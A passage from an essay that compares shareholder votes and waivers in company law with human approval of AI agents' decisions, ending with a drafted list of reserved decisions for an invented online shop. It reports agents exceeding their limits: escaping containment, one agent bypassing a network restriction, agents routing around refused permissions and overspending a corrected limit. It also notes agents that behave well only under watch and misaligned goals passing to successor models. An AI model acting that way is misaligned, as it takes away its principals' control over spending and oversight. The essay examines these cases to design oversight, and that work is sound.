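Swiss and German law leave less room for waivers. A Swiss board cannot hand over the duties in article 716a, and article 698 gives the shareholders' meeting its own non-transferable powers, including amending the articles of association and electing the board. The German Stock Corporation Act limits how far a company's articles of association can depart from the Act, and it voids any contract in which a shareholder promises to vote for whatever the management proposes.

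With fixed rules, investors don't have to check which rights earlier shareholders have signed away. The Authentix shareholders argued similarly that the words "Delaware corporation" work like a brand, so buyers who see them can expect certain basic protections. Montgomery-Reeves accepted that standard terms are useful, but pointed out that if certainty were the only aim, every rule in the statute would have to be mandatory.

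Fixed rules also prevent bargains that would help both sides. Suppose an investor offers the bakery chain's owners $10 million for some of their shares, or $10.3 million if they give up appraisal on the rest. The investor would pay more because it wants to resell the chain later without an unpredictable court valuation. If the owners think appraisal is worth $100,000 to them, the higher offer leaves them $200,000 better off, but a ban on waivers would prevent them from taking it.

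### Waivers proposed midway

This argument depends on the owners knowing what they are selling. Bebchuk's 1989 article *Limiting Contractual Freedom in Corporate Law* distinguishes a company's original charter from later amendments. Founders who write bad terms into a charter get less for their shares, so they have a reason to write good ones. Once the public owns the shares, managers who propose a bad amendment bear only a small part of its cost, and most shareholders own too few shares for studying it to be worthwhile.

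Managers can also attach a benefit to the waiver. Suppose the chain's board offers a special dividend of $1 a share if shareholders agree to staggered terms for directors, a change that will reduce the value of each share by 60 cents. Shareholders accept because they gain a net 40 cents a share. They would have been better off with the dividend alone, but the board did not offer that. Jeffrey Gordon's *The Mandatory Structure of Corporate Law*, from the same year, defends some unchangeable rules as protection against this kind of opportunistic amendment.

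The Fugue funds also signed midway, when the company was short of cash, but each agreed individually and had other options. In a vote on a charter amendment, by contrast, the majority can waive the rights of a shareholder who voted no. If she can't sell her shares, as is common in a private company, she can't escape the result either.

A waiver can also harm people who never signed it. If the holders of most shares in a company give up appraisal, a buyer risks less by offering a low price, and the remaining shareholders receive that price too. The law professor Jill Fisch makes this objection in an article that Montgomery-Reeves cites. The judge regarded the deterrent effect of appraisal as a side benefit, not its purpose. Even if that is the right reading of the statute, the other shareholders may still get less for their shares.

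### Regulating how people change a rule

A legislature can allow waivers only under certain conditions. Lawyers call the conditions for changing a rule "altering rules". Rauterberg and Sanga, in *Altering Rules* (2024), apply this idea to shareholders who contract around company law.

Delaware law, for example, bars a charter from making shareholders pay the company's legal costs when they sue over its internal affairs. But according to the explanatory notes to the bill, which Montgomery-Reeves discusses, a shareholder can agree to pay those costs in a document she signs herself. The legislature therefore allows a waiver only if the shareholder who would have to pay agrees individually.

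Altering rules can become stricter as the right becomes more important. A waiver of appraisal might need only a signature, while a waiver of the right to sue might also need a narrow description of the transaction. The drawback is that a court may apply these conditions only years later. Rich had a valid promise from experienced investors but still had to defend the lawsuit. Section 122(18) has the opposite weakness, because it lets a board promise vetoes by contract without asking the other shareholders.

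### Exxon's standing instructions

American securities rules normally limit a proxy, a shareholder's permission for someone else to vote her shares, to the next meeting. In September 2025, staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) agreed not to recommend enforcement action against ExxonMobil for a programme that lets small investors tell the company to vote their shares as the board recommends at every future meeting. According to the law firm Skadden, the programme responds to low turnout among such investors, and the SEC had asked for views on the idea in 2010.

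A participant can apply the instruction to all matters, or exclude contested director elections and any acquisition, merger or divestiture that legally requires shareholder approval, according to GableGotwals' *ExxonMobil Breaks New Ground with Retail Voting Program Authorized by SEC*. Arnold & Porter's *SEC Confirms No Enforcement Recommendation for the Exxon Mobil Retail Voting Program* (2025) lists several safeguards that the SEC staff relied on: only retail investors can join, they have to opt in, they can leave, and the company reminds them once a year. Willkie's *Shifting from Manual to Automatic* (2025) adds that a company may close the opt-out for a particular meeting after filing its proxy statement, but a participant can still override her instruction by sending a proxy card.

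These instructions could decide a close vote. Suppose the bakery chain adopts such a programme and then proposes a charter amendment, which needs a majority of its million shares. Holders of 450,000 shares vote yes, holders of 250,000 vote no, and the rest don't vote, so the amendment fails. If the holders of 60,000 of the unvoted shares had signed up, the amendment would have passed with 510,000 votes, even though no additional shareholders had read it. But those shareholders hadn't considered the amendment when their silence counted as a no, either.

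Seward & Kissel's *The Next Move in Retail Shareholder Voting* objects that many participants may stop paying attention and not know what is on the agenda. The programme also only casts votes that follow the board's recommendations, so an investor who distrusts the board cannot use it to vote against every proposal. The company wrote the invitations, samples of which it filed two days after the SEC staff's letter, according to Jones Day's *ExxonMobil Announces First-of-its-Kind Retail Voting Program* (2025).

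The following spring, Exxon proposed moving its legal home from New Jersey to Texas. New York City's comptroller, Mark Levine, opposed both the move and the way the company was running the voting programme, arguing in *Letter to Exxon Mobil shareholders* (2026) that they would entrench the company's leadership and disenfranchise shareholders.

The move to another state reveals a gap in the more cautious of the two instructions. Such a move is one of Bebchuk's "rules-of-the-game" decisions, on which shareholders most need a say, but the instruction excepts only contested elections and certain deals. It would therefore apply to the move unless the company carried out the move through a merger. Participants could override the instruction, but only if they noticed that this vote was unusual.

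### Automatic approval for AI agents

Similarly, users of coding agents can typically allow one command, allow all commands of the same kind, or turn off permission requests altogether. In 2025, for example, Anthropic's Claude Code had an option, whose name began with "dangerously", to skip every permission request. Users can turn the requests back on, so skipping them gives very broad standing consent rather than permanently surrendering the right to approve. But turning them back on does not restore a database the agent has already deleted.

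In a companion report to the Singapore Consensus on AI safety research, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) describe how some AI agent products handle approval. LangChain's software lets a person approve, edit or reject an agent's use of a tool, under a policy that the user can adjust. OpenAI's Operator asked for confirmation before acts with real consequences, required the user to watch it on sensitive sites such as email, and refused some high-risk tasks entirely. Users could not waive those refusals, much as a German company cannot drop a vote that the statute requires.

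Bengio and colleagues accept that people cannot approve every action an agent takes during a long task. They recommend that developers use performance data to decide when to relax approvals as an agent proves reliable, so that its autonomy is "earned rather than granted by default". They also recommend that the remaining checks depend on how risky and how reversible an action is.

The agent needs a longer track record when its mistakes cost more. Suppose a bad flour order costs the bakery chain $300 and checking an order costs $15 of the purchasing manager's time. Checking pays only if more than one order in twenty is bad. An agent that got one order in twenty wrong would have only about a 5% chance of placing 59 good orders in a row. After a run that long, the manager has fairly good evidence that she can stop checking every order.

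Suppose the agent also negotiates yearly supply contracts. A bad contract costs $60,000 and a proper check costs $300, so checking pays if more than one contract in 200 is bad. To be as confident as before that the rate is lower than that, she would need to see about 600 good contracts in a row, which would take sixty years if the chain signs ten a year. An agent can therefore build a long enough record to act without approval on small, frequent decisions, but hardly ever on large, rare ones. She also can't infer much about how it handles contracts from its record with flour orders.

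The calculation assumes that the agent will keep behaving the same way. A new version of the model may behave differently, and Bengio and colleagues describe agents that change through experience as a moving target. An agent might also behave well because somebody is checking. The companion report does not address agents that work as built but pursue the wrong goals, and a clean record under supervision is weakest as evidence about those agents. After relaxing approvals, the manager should keep checking a random sample of orders and resume checking all of them if she finds a serious error.

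### Testing a waiver

These cases suggest that a waiver should be specific, informed, revocable and time-limited, and that the agent whose power it increases should not write it.

| Condition | Authentix | Fugue | Exxon | AI agent with requests switched off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific | Any sale that the board and Carlyle approved | A sale that met eight criteria | All matters, with an option to exclude some | No |
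| Informed | Yes, with lawyers | Yes, experienced investors | About the programme, but not about future proposals | Depends on the user's experience |
| Revocable | No | No | Yes, free of charge | Yes, for future actions |
| Time-limited | No; Carlyle used it after nine years | Rich used it within a year | No, but with annual reminders | Depends on the product |
| Who wanted it | The new investor | The new investor | The company's management | Usually the user, from options the maker wrote |

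The two waivers that courts upheld both fail the test of revocability. Carlyle and Rich had paid for those promises by investing, and a promise that the other side could withdraw would have been worth little to them. A permanent waiver makes sense only when somebody pays for it. Automatic approval for the bakery chain's ordering agent doesn't attract investors, so the purchasing manager loses nothing by keeping the right to change her mind.

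A specific permission helps only if it describes what the agent can do with it. A user might let an agent run any script in one folder, thinking this is safer than letting it delete files. But if the agent can also write the scripts, it can write one that deletes files. The permission should cover effects as well as commands, as the *Avatex* clause did for mergers.

To give an informed waiver under *Manti*, a person must be able to foresee when it will matter, but she need not know each future decision. A user can't foresee this on her first day with an agent, though she may be able to after a month of reading its requests. According to Bengio and colleagues, Anthropic found that experienced users approve automatically more often but also interrupt the agent more often. This suggests that some of them replace approval with supervision rather than losing interest.

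If Exxon's participants ignore their annual reminder, their instruction stays in force. With a yearly time limit, it would end unless they renewed it. An agent's standing permission could likewise expire after three months, or earlier if the agent's maker updates the model. If it expires too often, though, the manager will find renewal a nuisance and do it without thinking.

The last condition matters because an agent can influence the choice even if it never argues for more freedom. Bengio and colleagues report that both Perplexity and Anthropic regard approval fatigue as a weakness, since people who see too many requests stop reading them. An agent that asks about trivial matters all day gives its user a reason to switch the requests off, even if no one intended this. The manager is also likely to choose badly if she is offered the option of standing permission alongside her fortieth request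 of the day. The chain could instead have her review the agent's permissions and order history once a month, when no request is waiting.

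## Whether the same reasons apply to AI agents

The bakery chain can choose how much freedom to give its ordering agent, and can revise that choice every month. But the law bars AI systems from making some decisions, so the chain cannot delegate those to the agent.

### Decisions that the law keeps for people

Delaware requires every director to be a natural person, and Germany requires the same for both of a stock corporation's boards. Britain lets one company serve as a director of another if at least one other director is a natural person, but an AI system can't be a director there either, because it is not a legal person of any kind.

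The Frankfurt law professor Katja Langenbucher argued in 2025 that boards may still use AI as long as they own the decision. Directors who voted for whatever a system recommended, without questioning it, would hardly own the decision. They would be much like Trans Union's directors, who approved a merger based on a twenty-minute talk.

Delaware directors have another reason to be careful with AI systems. Section 141(e) of the Delaware Code protects them when they rely in good faith on company records, or on what officers, employees and carefully chosen experts tell them. An AI system is not an officer, employee or expert, so a board is probably safer if the finance chief checks the system's valuation and presents it as her own.

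Other laws protect the people a decision affects. In September 2026 California barred employers from letting AI alone decide to fire someone. Since January 2025 the state has also barred health insurers from letting software refuse a treatment as medically unnecessary. A licensed doctor, or another licensed professional competent in the field, has to make that decision.

Article 22 of the European Union's data protection regulation gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still ask for a human to step in and can contest the outcome.

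The word "solely" causes difficulty because a manager could click "confirm" on every dismissal that an agent proposes, and a human would formally have made each decision. The EU's Court of Justice dealt with a similar problem in a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German agency that calculates credit scores for lenders. It held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. The court was therefore looking for real rather than formal authority. This seems right, given that analysts in Anthropic's trial chose the option their agent favoured 86% of the time.

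### What AI companies keep for people

AI companies have the most experience of delegating to AI agents. Pistillo and colleagues divide the work these companies delegate into doing research, reviewing it, and making decisions about it. At Anthropic, agents "led" 26% of AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. An agent leads a task when it completes most of it from a general request, while people supervise, correct and approve its work.

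Decision-making has shifted to AI agents the least. Chief executives, chief scientists and safety committees still give final approval for the most consequential steps. But Pistillo and colleagues find it unclear which of these decisions the companies have committed to reserving for humans however capable the agents become. A classification of AI research tasks by the research group Epoch AI doesn't settle this, because it includes deciding which experiment to run next but not deciding whether to relax the monitoring of agents.

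They therefore suggest some candidates, which the table compares with decisions in an ordinary company.

| Candidate for human approval | Closest decision at the bakery chain | Would shareholders vote on it? |
|---|---|---|
| Starting a costly training run, or scaling up experiments | Building the bread factory | No |
| Deploying a model, inside the company or to the public | Launching a new product | No |
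| Weakening the oversight of AI agents | Amending the charter so that directors are harder to remove | Yes |
| Building further on a particular version of a model | Choosing a design for future shops | No |
| Delaying or pausing work for safety reasons | Closing a shop after a fire inspection | No |
| Retiring or replacing a model | Replacing a senior manager | No |

Only one row resembles a decision on Delaware's list, and the rest look more like matters that a board would keep for itself instead of leaving to its managers. Pistillo and colleagues chose decisions whose effects would be severe or hard to reverse if they were wrong. Their criteria were in effect size and irreversibility, which were the two worst predictors of when shareholders vote.

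Anthropic may soon have to list the decisions it reserves for humans. It publicly filed the prospectus for its share offering on 26 October 2026 and amended it on 2 November, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1*. In the amended version, quoted by Pistillo and colleagues, the company says it is considering "human review and approval of certain decisions" as agents take on more of its research, but it does not name the decisions. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that Anthropic doesn't currently expect its Claude models to be able to design their successors safely without meaningful human oversight.

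In the amended prospectus, the company also warned that it might soon meet its safety policy's threshold for AI roughly doubling the pace of progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that the company said in a second amendment on 10 November that it had met the threshold, based on what it expects from future models. According to a document dated a day earlier, its newest released model had not met the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain. Both statements can be true, but it is a bit uncomfortable that the company reached this point before saying which decisions people will keep.

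A published commitment would be better than the present practice, because a practice can lapse without anyone deciding to end it. But the company would also have to build the limit into its systems. A manager who tries to sell all forty bakeries will fail because the buyer's lawyers ask for proof of the shareholder vote, whereas a database can be deleted without anyone checking for approval. Pistillo and colleagues note that agents with strong hacking skills have already got around restrictions meant to contain them, and want companies to disclose every case in which an agent took a decision reserved for people.

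### An agent with nothing to lose

Shareholders can leave large decisions to managers partly because managers can be sued and can lose their savings or careers over their mistakes. An AI agent can't be sued and has no savings or career to lose. That argument for delegating therefore doesn't apply to agents, which gives an agent's principal a reason to reserve large decisions that shareholders would leave to managers.

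This difference is easy to exaggerate, though, because human managers also have few assets at stake in the largest decisions. A manager who earns $90,000 a year can't repay the cost of a $30 million factory, and Delaware lets companies excuse their directors from paying damages for carelessness. Concern for their careers probably restrains managers more than the threat of a lawsuit does.

An AI agent is also much easier to replace than a board. The chain can switch off its ordering agent immediately, while shareholders whose directors serve staggered terms may need two annual elections to replace a majority of the board. Switching off the agent prevents further bad orders but doesn't recover money already spent. The chain should therefore base the approval threshold on how much it could afford to lose before anyone notices a problem.

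It is unsettled whether a user could recover the loss from the agent's maker, as Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents* describes. Anthropic told investors that the limits on liability in its contracts may not be enforceable or adequate, and that it is unclear when an agent's action legally binds whoever deployed it. The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, an American consumer protection and competition regulator, has suggested that liability would fall on developers or on the users who instruct the agents. Anthropic's warning about possible claims doesn't mean that customers will win them, so until courts have decided some cases, a careful user would assume that she will bear the loss.

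### Forty copies of one mistake

Suppose each of the chain's forty shops has a human manager who picks its suppliers. A dishonest supplier offers every manager a deal that would cost the shop $3,000, and each has a 5% chance of accepting it. If they decide independently, about two accept, and the chain loses around $6,000.

If forty copies of one AI agent do the same job, they will tend to react alike, so there might be a 5% chance that all forty accept and a 95% chance that none does. The average loss is still $6,000, but the worst realistic outcome is $120,000.

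Real copies wouldn't be quite this uniform, since each has somewhat different information, and human managers aren't fully independent, since they talk to each other and copy each other's mistakes. But the difference between copies and managers is large enough to matter when writing a limit. A cap of $5,000 on each agent's orders does little if forty agents can each spend $5,000 on the same day for the same bad reason. The chain also needs a cap on their combined spending. And it should reserve any change that would reach all the copies at once, such as a new version of the software, or try it in two or three shops first.

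At AI companies the mistake can also pass to the next generation of models. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, the company warns in its prospectus that models could reproduce their flaws in future models, and that this would be "difficult to detect or remediate". Pistillo and colleagues describe a cycle in which an agent with the wrong goals passes them on by influencing its successor's training. A bad chief executive may also choose a bad successor, but the problem could spread further with AI because an agent could help train thousands of successors.

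### Speed and volume

If these were the only differences, an AI agent should need approval more often than a human manager. But people can't keep up with agents. Pistillo and colleagues report that OpenAI's research organisation uses 5.7 working days of agent effort for every day of human work.

They also estimate that if an incident at Anthropic produced 5,000 warnings, the company's staff would need nearly two years to review them at their present rate of about 50 records of agent activity a week. Staff would presumably work faster in an emergency, but they would have to work many times faster to clear the backlog promptly.

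Delay from approvals also matters more as agents improve. Suppose a project takes people 100 hours, ten of which go on approvals. If agents do everything else in nine hours, approvals take up more than half of the remaining 19. Agents ten times faster again would only cut the total to about 11 hours. At that point, the company can save much more time by dropping approvals than by buying better agents, so a competitor that drops them will pull ahead. This is a good reason to expect pressure to shorten any list of reserved decisions, though it doesn't show that the approvals were worthless.

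Prior approval is also more important for some decisions because agents act quickly. In September 2026 an OpenAI agent got around a network restriction and contacted an outside chatbot. The company's monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the case three minutes later, but the run didn't stop for another two and a half hours. In that time, an agent could make thousands of purchases or delete every file it could reach.

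The chain can let an agent act before getting approval if the chain can undo the result. Otherwise, it should require approval first. When there are too many transactions to approve individually, it can approve a total instead, as a board does when it adopts an annual budget and lets managers spend within it. The purchasing manager could approve a weekly plan for 500 orders and review only the orders that depart from it.

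### Agents that judge better than their reviewers

Approval might even make decisions worse. Suppose ten of the agent's 1,000 orders are bad. Each bad order costs the chain $1,000 and each good one earns it $100. The purchasing manager stops six of the bad orders but also wrongly refuses about 50 of the good ones (5%). She saves the chain $6,000 but loses it about $5,000 in earnings, so her approval gains it only about $1,000, even if her time is free.

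A better agent might place only two bad orders in 1,000. If she is no better at telling bad orders from good ones, she now saves about $1,200 and still gives up $5,000, so the chain would do better without her.

The result changes if a single mistake costs $100,000, because she then saves about $120,000. So as agents improve, a principal should delegate ordinary decisions first and keep those where an error would be ruinous. Ruinous decisions are often also rare, which gives an agent little chance to build a record on them.

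Some decisions, such as a vote to sell a company, also depend partly on what the principal wants. An agent may forecast the chain's profits better than any of its owners, but it can't work out from the accounts whether they would like to retire. Better forecasts are a reason for owners to listen to the agent's advice, but much less of a reason to let it decide for them.

Others expect human approval to become pointless soon. Pistillo and colleagues, who regard this as dangerous, report that leading AI companies expect agents to develop their own successors without people between 2027 and 2028. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if the current acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. If she is roughly right, a list that depends on people understanding what they approve would be out of date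 almost immediately.

The evidence behind this comes mainly from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* summarises METR's investigation of Anthropic. Scores on the company's own capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. It also found that human researchers remained in control, although there were "some signs" that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. These figures measure how fast the models improve, so they don't show whether an agent would make a better decision than a safety committee about releasing a model.

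### AI systems as directors

If AI agents come to judge better than people, the ban on AI directors may look like prejudice. In a 2019 article, the law professor Martin Petrin predicted that AI would gradually take over the work of managers and directors. An AI director could read every contract and would have no social ties to the chief executive.

The rule that directors must be natural persons already had critics for other reasons. Stephen Bainbridge and Todd Henderson proposed in 2014 that a company should be free to hire another firm to serve as its entire board, much as it hires a firm of auditors. Such a firm would have assets, a reputation and other clients to lose. It might use an AI system for most of the work, and shareholders could still sue the firm if the work was bad. On this view, someone must answer for the board's decisions, but it need not be a human being.

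This idea is more promising than giving software a board seat, but it would require a different kind of board. Suppose five directors each have a 20% chance of misjudging a merger. If they judge independently, a majority would be wrong about 6% of the time. Five copies of one AI system would be wrong about 20% of the time, so the company would in effect have one director with five votes. Human directors aren't independent either, since they all hear the same presentation, but they are rarely that similar.

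### The board's protection from its shareholders

Company law also protects a board's discretion from its shareholders, which is why Ken Moelis's vetoes over his bank were challenged in court. Nobody could object on those grounds to a list of decisions that an AI agent must ask about. If the bakery chain makes its agent ask before every order, it may be wasting money, but it takes nothing that belongs to the agent. Even someone who thinks that AI systems might have interests need not conclude that they have a right to run someone else's business.

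The default for an AI agent can therefore be the reverse of a board's. A board may decide everything except what the statute or charter withholds, so it keeps any decision not on that list, as the Hamburg port's shareholders discovered. An agent's principal can instead list what the agent may do and reserve all other decisions. This works well for an agent with a narrow job but badly for an assignment like turning $100,000 into $1 million, because the user can't list the useful steps in advance and wants the agent to find them.

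An agent's discretion does deserve protection in one case, when it works for more than one owner. Directors are free from the majority's orders partly because they owe duties to the minority too. Suppose the chain and the flour miller use one AI agent to buy ingredients for their joint dough company. If the miller could instruct the agent without the chain's consent, it could have the agent buy all the company's flour from the miller at a high price. To protect each owner from the other, the agreement should bar either from giving the agent orders alone.

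### People outside the company

Shareholder votes protect people who have invested money. If a merger closes a bakery that a village depends on, the shareholders may welcome the closure, and the villagers have no vote.

This hardly matters for a flour order, because the chain bears nearly all of the cost of a mistake, but it matters a great deal for other decisions. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes a warning in the prospectus that AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". Most of the people harmed by such actions would not be Anthropic's shareholders.

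Under Anthropic's own voting structure, shareholder approval would do little for the public. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus by the blogger thezvi, reports that the founders will hold a single share with 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters. A trust with no financial stake will elect most of the directors, though the founders and employees together can overrule it. The trust comes closest to representing the public, but the blogger calls it "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

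Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct materially affects. But under section 367 of the Delaware Code, only shareholders, and not injured outsiders, can sue to enforce that duty. Those who sue need 2% of the shares, or $2 million worth if the company is listed.

A person inside the company who approves a release is therefore a check on the AI agents, but not on the company, which profits from the release. Merger control is a better model. A competition authority can block a merger that both companies' boards and shareholders want, because it would raise prices for customers. The companies can't waive that review, and they shouldn't be able to waive any other approval that exists for the benefit of outsiders. An employer can't, for example, agree with its software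 supplier to ignore California's rule on dismissals.

### Agency law and administrative law

Kolt doubts that incentives, monitoring and enforcement will be enough to govern AI agents, because the agents work fast and their decisions can be hard to interpret. He calls for new technical and legal infrastructure to support inclusivity, visibility and liability.

If those three remedies fail, requiring approval becomes more valuable, because it doesn't depend on the agent fearing a penalty. But it has some of the same weaknesses. A reviewer who can't tell why an agent proposes a contract has to judge the contract from other evidence, and a fast agent can send her more proposals than she can review. His objection is therefore a strong argument for keeping the list of reserved decisions short, and for reserving decisions that a person can assess without knowing how the agent reached them.

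Another legal scholar, Caputo, regards administrative law, which governs public agencies, as the better source of rules for delegation. In several ways it does fit AI agents more closely. An agency has only the powers a legislature gives it. It must normally explain its decisions, and the people they affect can challenge them in court. Before an American agency adopts a rule, it usually has to publish a draft and consider the public's comments, which gives outsiders a say that company law doesn't offer them.

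American courts have also developed something like reserved decisions for government agencies. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court required clear authorisation from Congress before an agency decides a question of vast economic and political significance. Importance alone can therefore move a decision from an agency to Congress, though it can't move one from a board to shareholders. A federal appeals court held in 2004 that an agency may generally delegate decisions to its own staff, but not to outside bodies unless Congress has allowed it. A similar rule would suit an AI agent delegating part of its job to another company's agent.

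The drawbacks of administrative law are slowness and imprecision. Making a public rule can take years, and nobody will invite public comment on a routine purchase such as a flour order. "Vast significance" is also at least as vague as "substantially all". Company lawyers have put far more work than administrative lawyers into numerical thresholds, wording that covers indirect routes to the same result, and the terms of a waiver. It seems sensible to borrow these from company law for decisions that mainly affect the principal, and to use administrative law for decisions that mainly affect other people.

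Courts have also struggled in administrative law with approvals that nobody thought about. In 1936 the Supreme Court considered a complaint that the Secretary of Agriculture had set the fees at the Kansas City stockyards without studying the evidence himself, and it held that "the one who decides must hear". Five years later, in the same dispute, it ruled that courts should not question an official about how he reached a decision, which made the duty very hard to enforce. The bakery chain can check more easily, because its software can record whether the purchasing manager opened the competing quotes before she approved a contract and how long she spent on them.

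## A list of reserved decisions for one AI agent, worked through

This example uses an invented shop that sells garden tools online. The shop has yearly sales of $4 million and $600,000 in cash, and its only owner has an AI agent run it day to day. The agent takes about 2,000 actions a day. Most are replies to customers, price changes and parcel bookings, and about 250 are payments. The shop spends around $65,000 in an ordinary week. Its stock cost $480,000 and would sell for $800,000 at normal prices.

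There is no board, so the owner makes every decision she withholds from the agent. She can spare an hour or two a week for them.

### The first draft

The first line of her draft applies to every clause: "This covers any action, or series of actions, with the effect described, whatever the arrangement is called." The agent needs her approval to do any of the following.

| Clause | Reason |
|---|---|
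| 1. Change its own instructions or this list | It could otherwise remove every other clause |
| 2. Sell the business, or give anyone exclusive or permanent rights over its name, web address or customer list | She would no longer own the business she handed over |
| 3. Close the shop, or stop taking orders for more than two days | Customers may not come back |
| 4. Borrow, guarantee a debt, pledge property, or take money now in return for a later obligation | Debts can exceed the cash she trusted the agent with |
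| 5. Commit more than 5% of cash ($30,000) to one supplier within 30 days, counting everything the shop must pay before it can leave free of charge | She could lose this much and still pay her other suppliers on time |
| 6. Commit more than 15% of cash ($90,000) in total in a week | Many small orders can also empty the account |
| 7. Stop selling products that brought in more than 10% of last year's sales ($400,000) | This costs no cash but reduces what the shop earns |
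| 8. Do anything that leaves her in nearly the same position as clauses 1 to 7 | She can't foresee every harmful decision |
| 9. Change what it can spend or access, what its log records, who reads the log, or when somebody updates, replaces or switches off the agent | A faulty agent is the one most likely to loosen its own limits |
| 10. Buy from its maker, or give another agent any of its powers | The maker gains from the first, and the second could get round the limits |

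The first three clauses reserve decisions that would change the terms on which she handed over the shop or end the business, following the rule that best fitted Delaware's list. The clause on borrowing comes from investors' veto lists.

The weekly total matters because an agent can stay within the limit on each payment and still overspend. *SoK* (2026), a survey of payments between AI agents, describes how a series of valid payments can exceed the intended limit through repetition, splitting or timing.

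If the agent's limit rose with the shop's cash, the agent could raise it by paying suppliers late. The owner therefore sets the dollar amounts herself every three months. Between reviews, they fall if cash falls and can recover, but never above the amounts she set. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes a similar arrangement, in which an agent's authority can shrink and recover as conditions change, but only the principal can raise the ceiling.

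Wording the clauses by effect makes them harder to get round, but somebody or something has to work out what each action does. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, used a language model to sort agents' tools into categories such as spending, sending and deleting. In a simulated ban on each category, the sorting program failed to stop 14% of the tools in that category. The owner therefore also asks her bank to block any payment above $30,000 that she hasn't confirmed, which the bank can do without understanding the purchase.

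An instruction to ask before doing anything "risky" would be worse than a list, because reviewers can disagree about what is risky. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) had a language model play three reviewers who labelled 125 actions of a coding agent. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 safe and the cautious one 45.

### Published limits for AI agents

Official guidance leaves most of the list to whoever uses the agent. IMDA, Singapore's regulator for information and media technology, recommends human approval at significant checkpoints, such as high-stakes or irreversible actions, and regular audits of whether that oversight still works. Chinese guidelines from May 2026 divide decisions into those reserved to users, those that need a user's authorisation, and those an agent may take by itself. The clause on decision-making authority, as translated in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy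 framework for AI agents*, doesn't specify which decisions belong in which class.

Research papers give dollar limits mostly as illustrations. In *Think Before You Act* (2026), a purchasing agent must refer orders above $10,000, so a $45,000 order waits for a manager. The paying agent in *Provable Authority* (2026) has limits of $5,000 and $25,000, and payments above $25,000 also need a second person's approval. It can pay only approved suppliers and can't delegate its authority. The shop's $30,000 limit is higher than any of these, but nobody has shown that the lower limits work better.

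*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that an agent refer a decision if it isn't confident enough of success, if the action is irreversible, or if the cost exceeds the agent's spending limit. Unlike the shop's draft, this rule would cover deleting old records. But it might not cover a cheap subscription to the maker's software, which the shop can cancel at any time.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) includes a stricter policy. The agent may act alone in 7 of 84 combinations of circumstances, needs review in 42 and may not act in 35. Every order, payment and deletion that isn't forbidden needs review because it is irreversible. This policy would produce at least 250 review requests a day at the garden shop, mostly about postage.

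Irreversibility is too broad to be a clause by itself, since the shop can't recall a posted parcel either. *Bounded Agents* (2026) suggests a compromise of capping an agent's irreversible effects, alongside five other caps, including one on cost. The agent can't negotiate these caps, and when it passes work to another agent, they can fall but not rise.

### How the owner gives approval

Each request has to describe effects in words the owner understands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 31 of them, users had approved a prompt that showed a command but not what it would do to their files. In another 80, users had switched on automatic approval.

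The shop's requests must therefore fit on one page and state:

- what will be different afterwards
- the most it could cost, including the cost of leaving early
- whether the shop can undo it, and until when
- who receives the money
- which clause applies, and whether she has refused something similar before.

The agent attaches the original contract or quote, so that she doesn't have to rely on its summary.

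She answers requests herself, from an account the agent can't use. *AESP* (2026), a payment protocol for AI agents, likewise sends every review request to a human and doesn't let an agent approve requests from the agents below it. While she is on holiday, her accountant can approve only requests under clauses 5 to 7. The shop records who approved each request.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) also calls for controlling the number of requests, by narrowing what the agent may do or adding a second approver when there are too many. At the shop, if there are more than ten requests in a week, the agent stops taking on new suppliers and products until the owner has found out why.

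If nobody answers a request for approval within three days, the agent treats it as refused. This could leave the shop without stock, so the agent may meanwhile repeat last month's order from the same supplier, much as a deadlocked joint venture continues with last year's budget. The agent may also stop a loss, for instance by pausing a faulty advertisement, and tell her afterwards.

A refusal applies to the result as well as the request. According to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, agents look for other paths after someone denies them permission. If she refuses $40,000 of spades from one supplier, the agent can't buy the same spades from two others.

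If the agent makes an unapproved commitment, it must stop all new spending, tell her the same day, and cancel the order if cancelling is free. The supplier may still be able to enforce the order, because the shop let the agent buy on its behalf. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a company that mistakenly authorises an agent to spend $20,000 instead of $10,000. The company corrects the limit during the negotiations, but the agent, which checked the limit only at the start, closes the deal above the new one. The company's only remaining recourse is the online marketplace's dispute process.

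The garden shop can make this less likely by checking the limit again at signing. It also tells suppliers on its order form that a commitment above $30,000 binds the shop only once the owner has confirmed it. She can approve an order afterwards, but only in writing, so the agent can't treat her silence as consent.

She reviews the list every three months and whenever the maker updates the model. In *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, Dixon (2026) argues that an AI system's authority should change as evidence of its reliability changes. In simulations, such a policy beat fixed rules when the AI was fragile, improving or good. When the AI was persistently poor, a simpler rule that stayed close to a trusted alternative did better. This supports raising the purchase limit after a good record.

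She can waive only the size limits in advance, because purchases are frequent enough for the agent to build a record. A waiver names a supplier, sets a maximum and expires after three months. Approving a single order doesn't change the standing limit. *Provable Authority* treats a single approval the same way.

### Ten decisions

The table shows what happens when the agent considers ten decisions under the first draft.

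| Decision | Approval needed? | Why |
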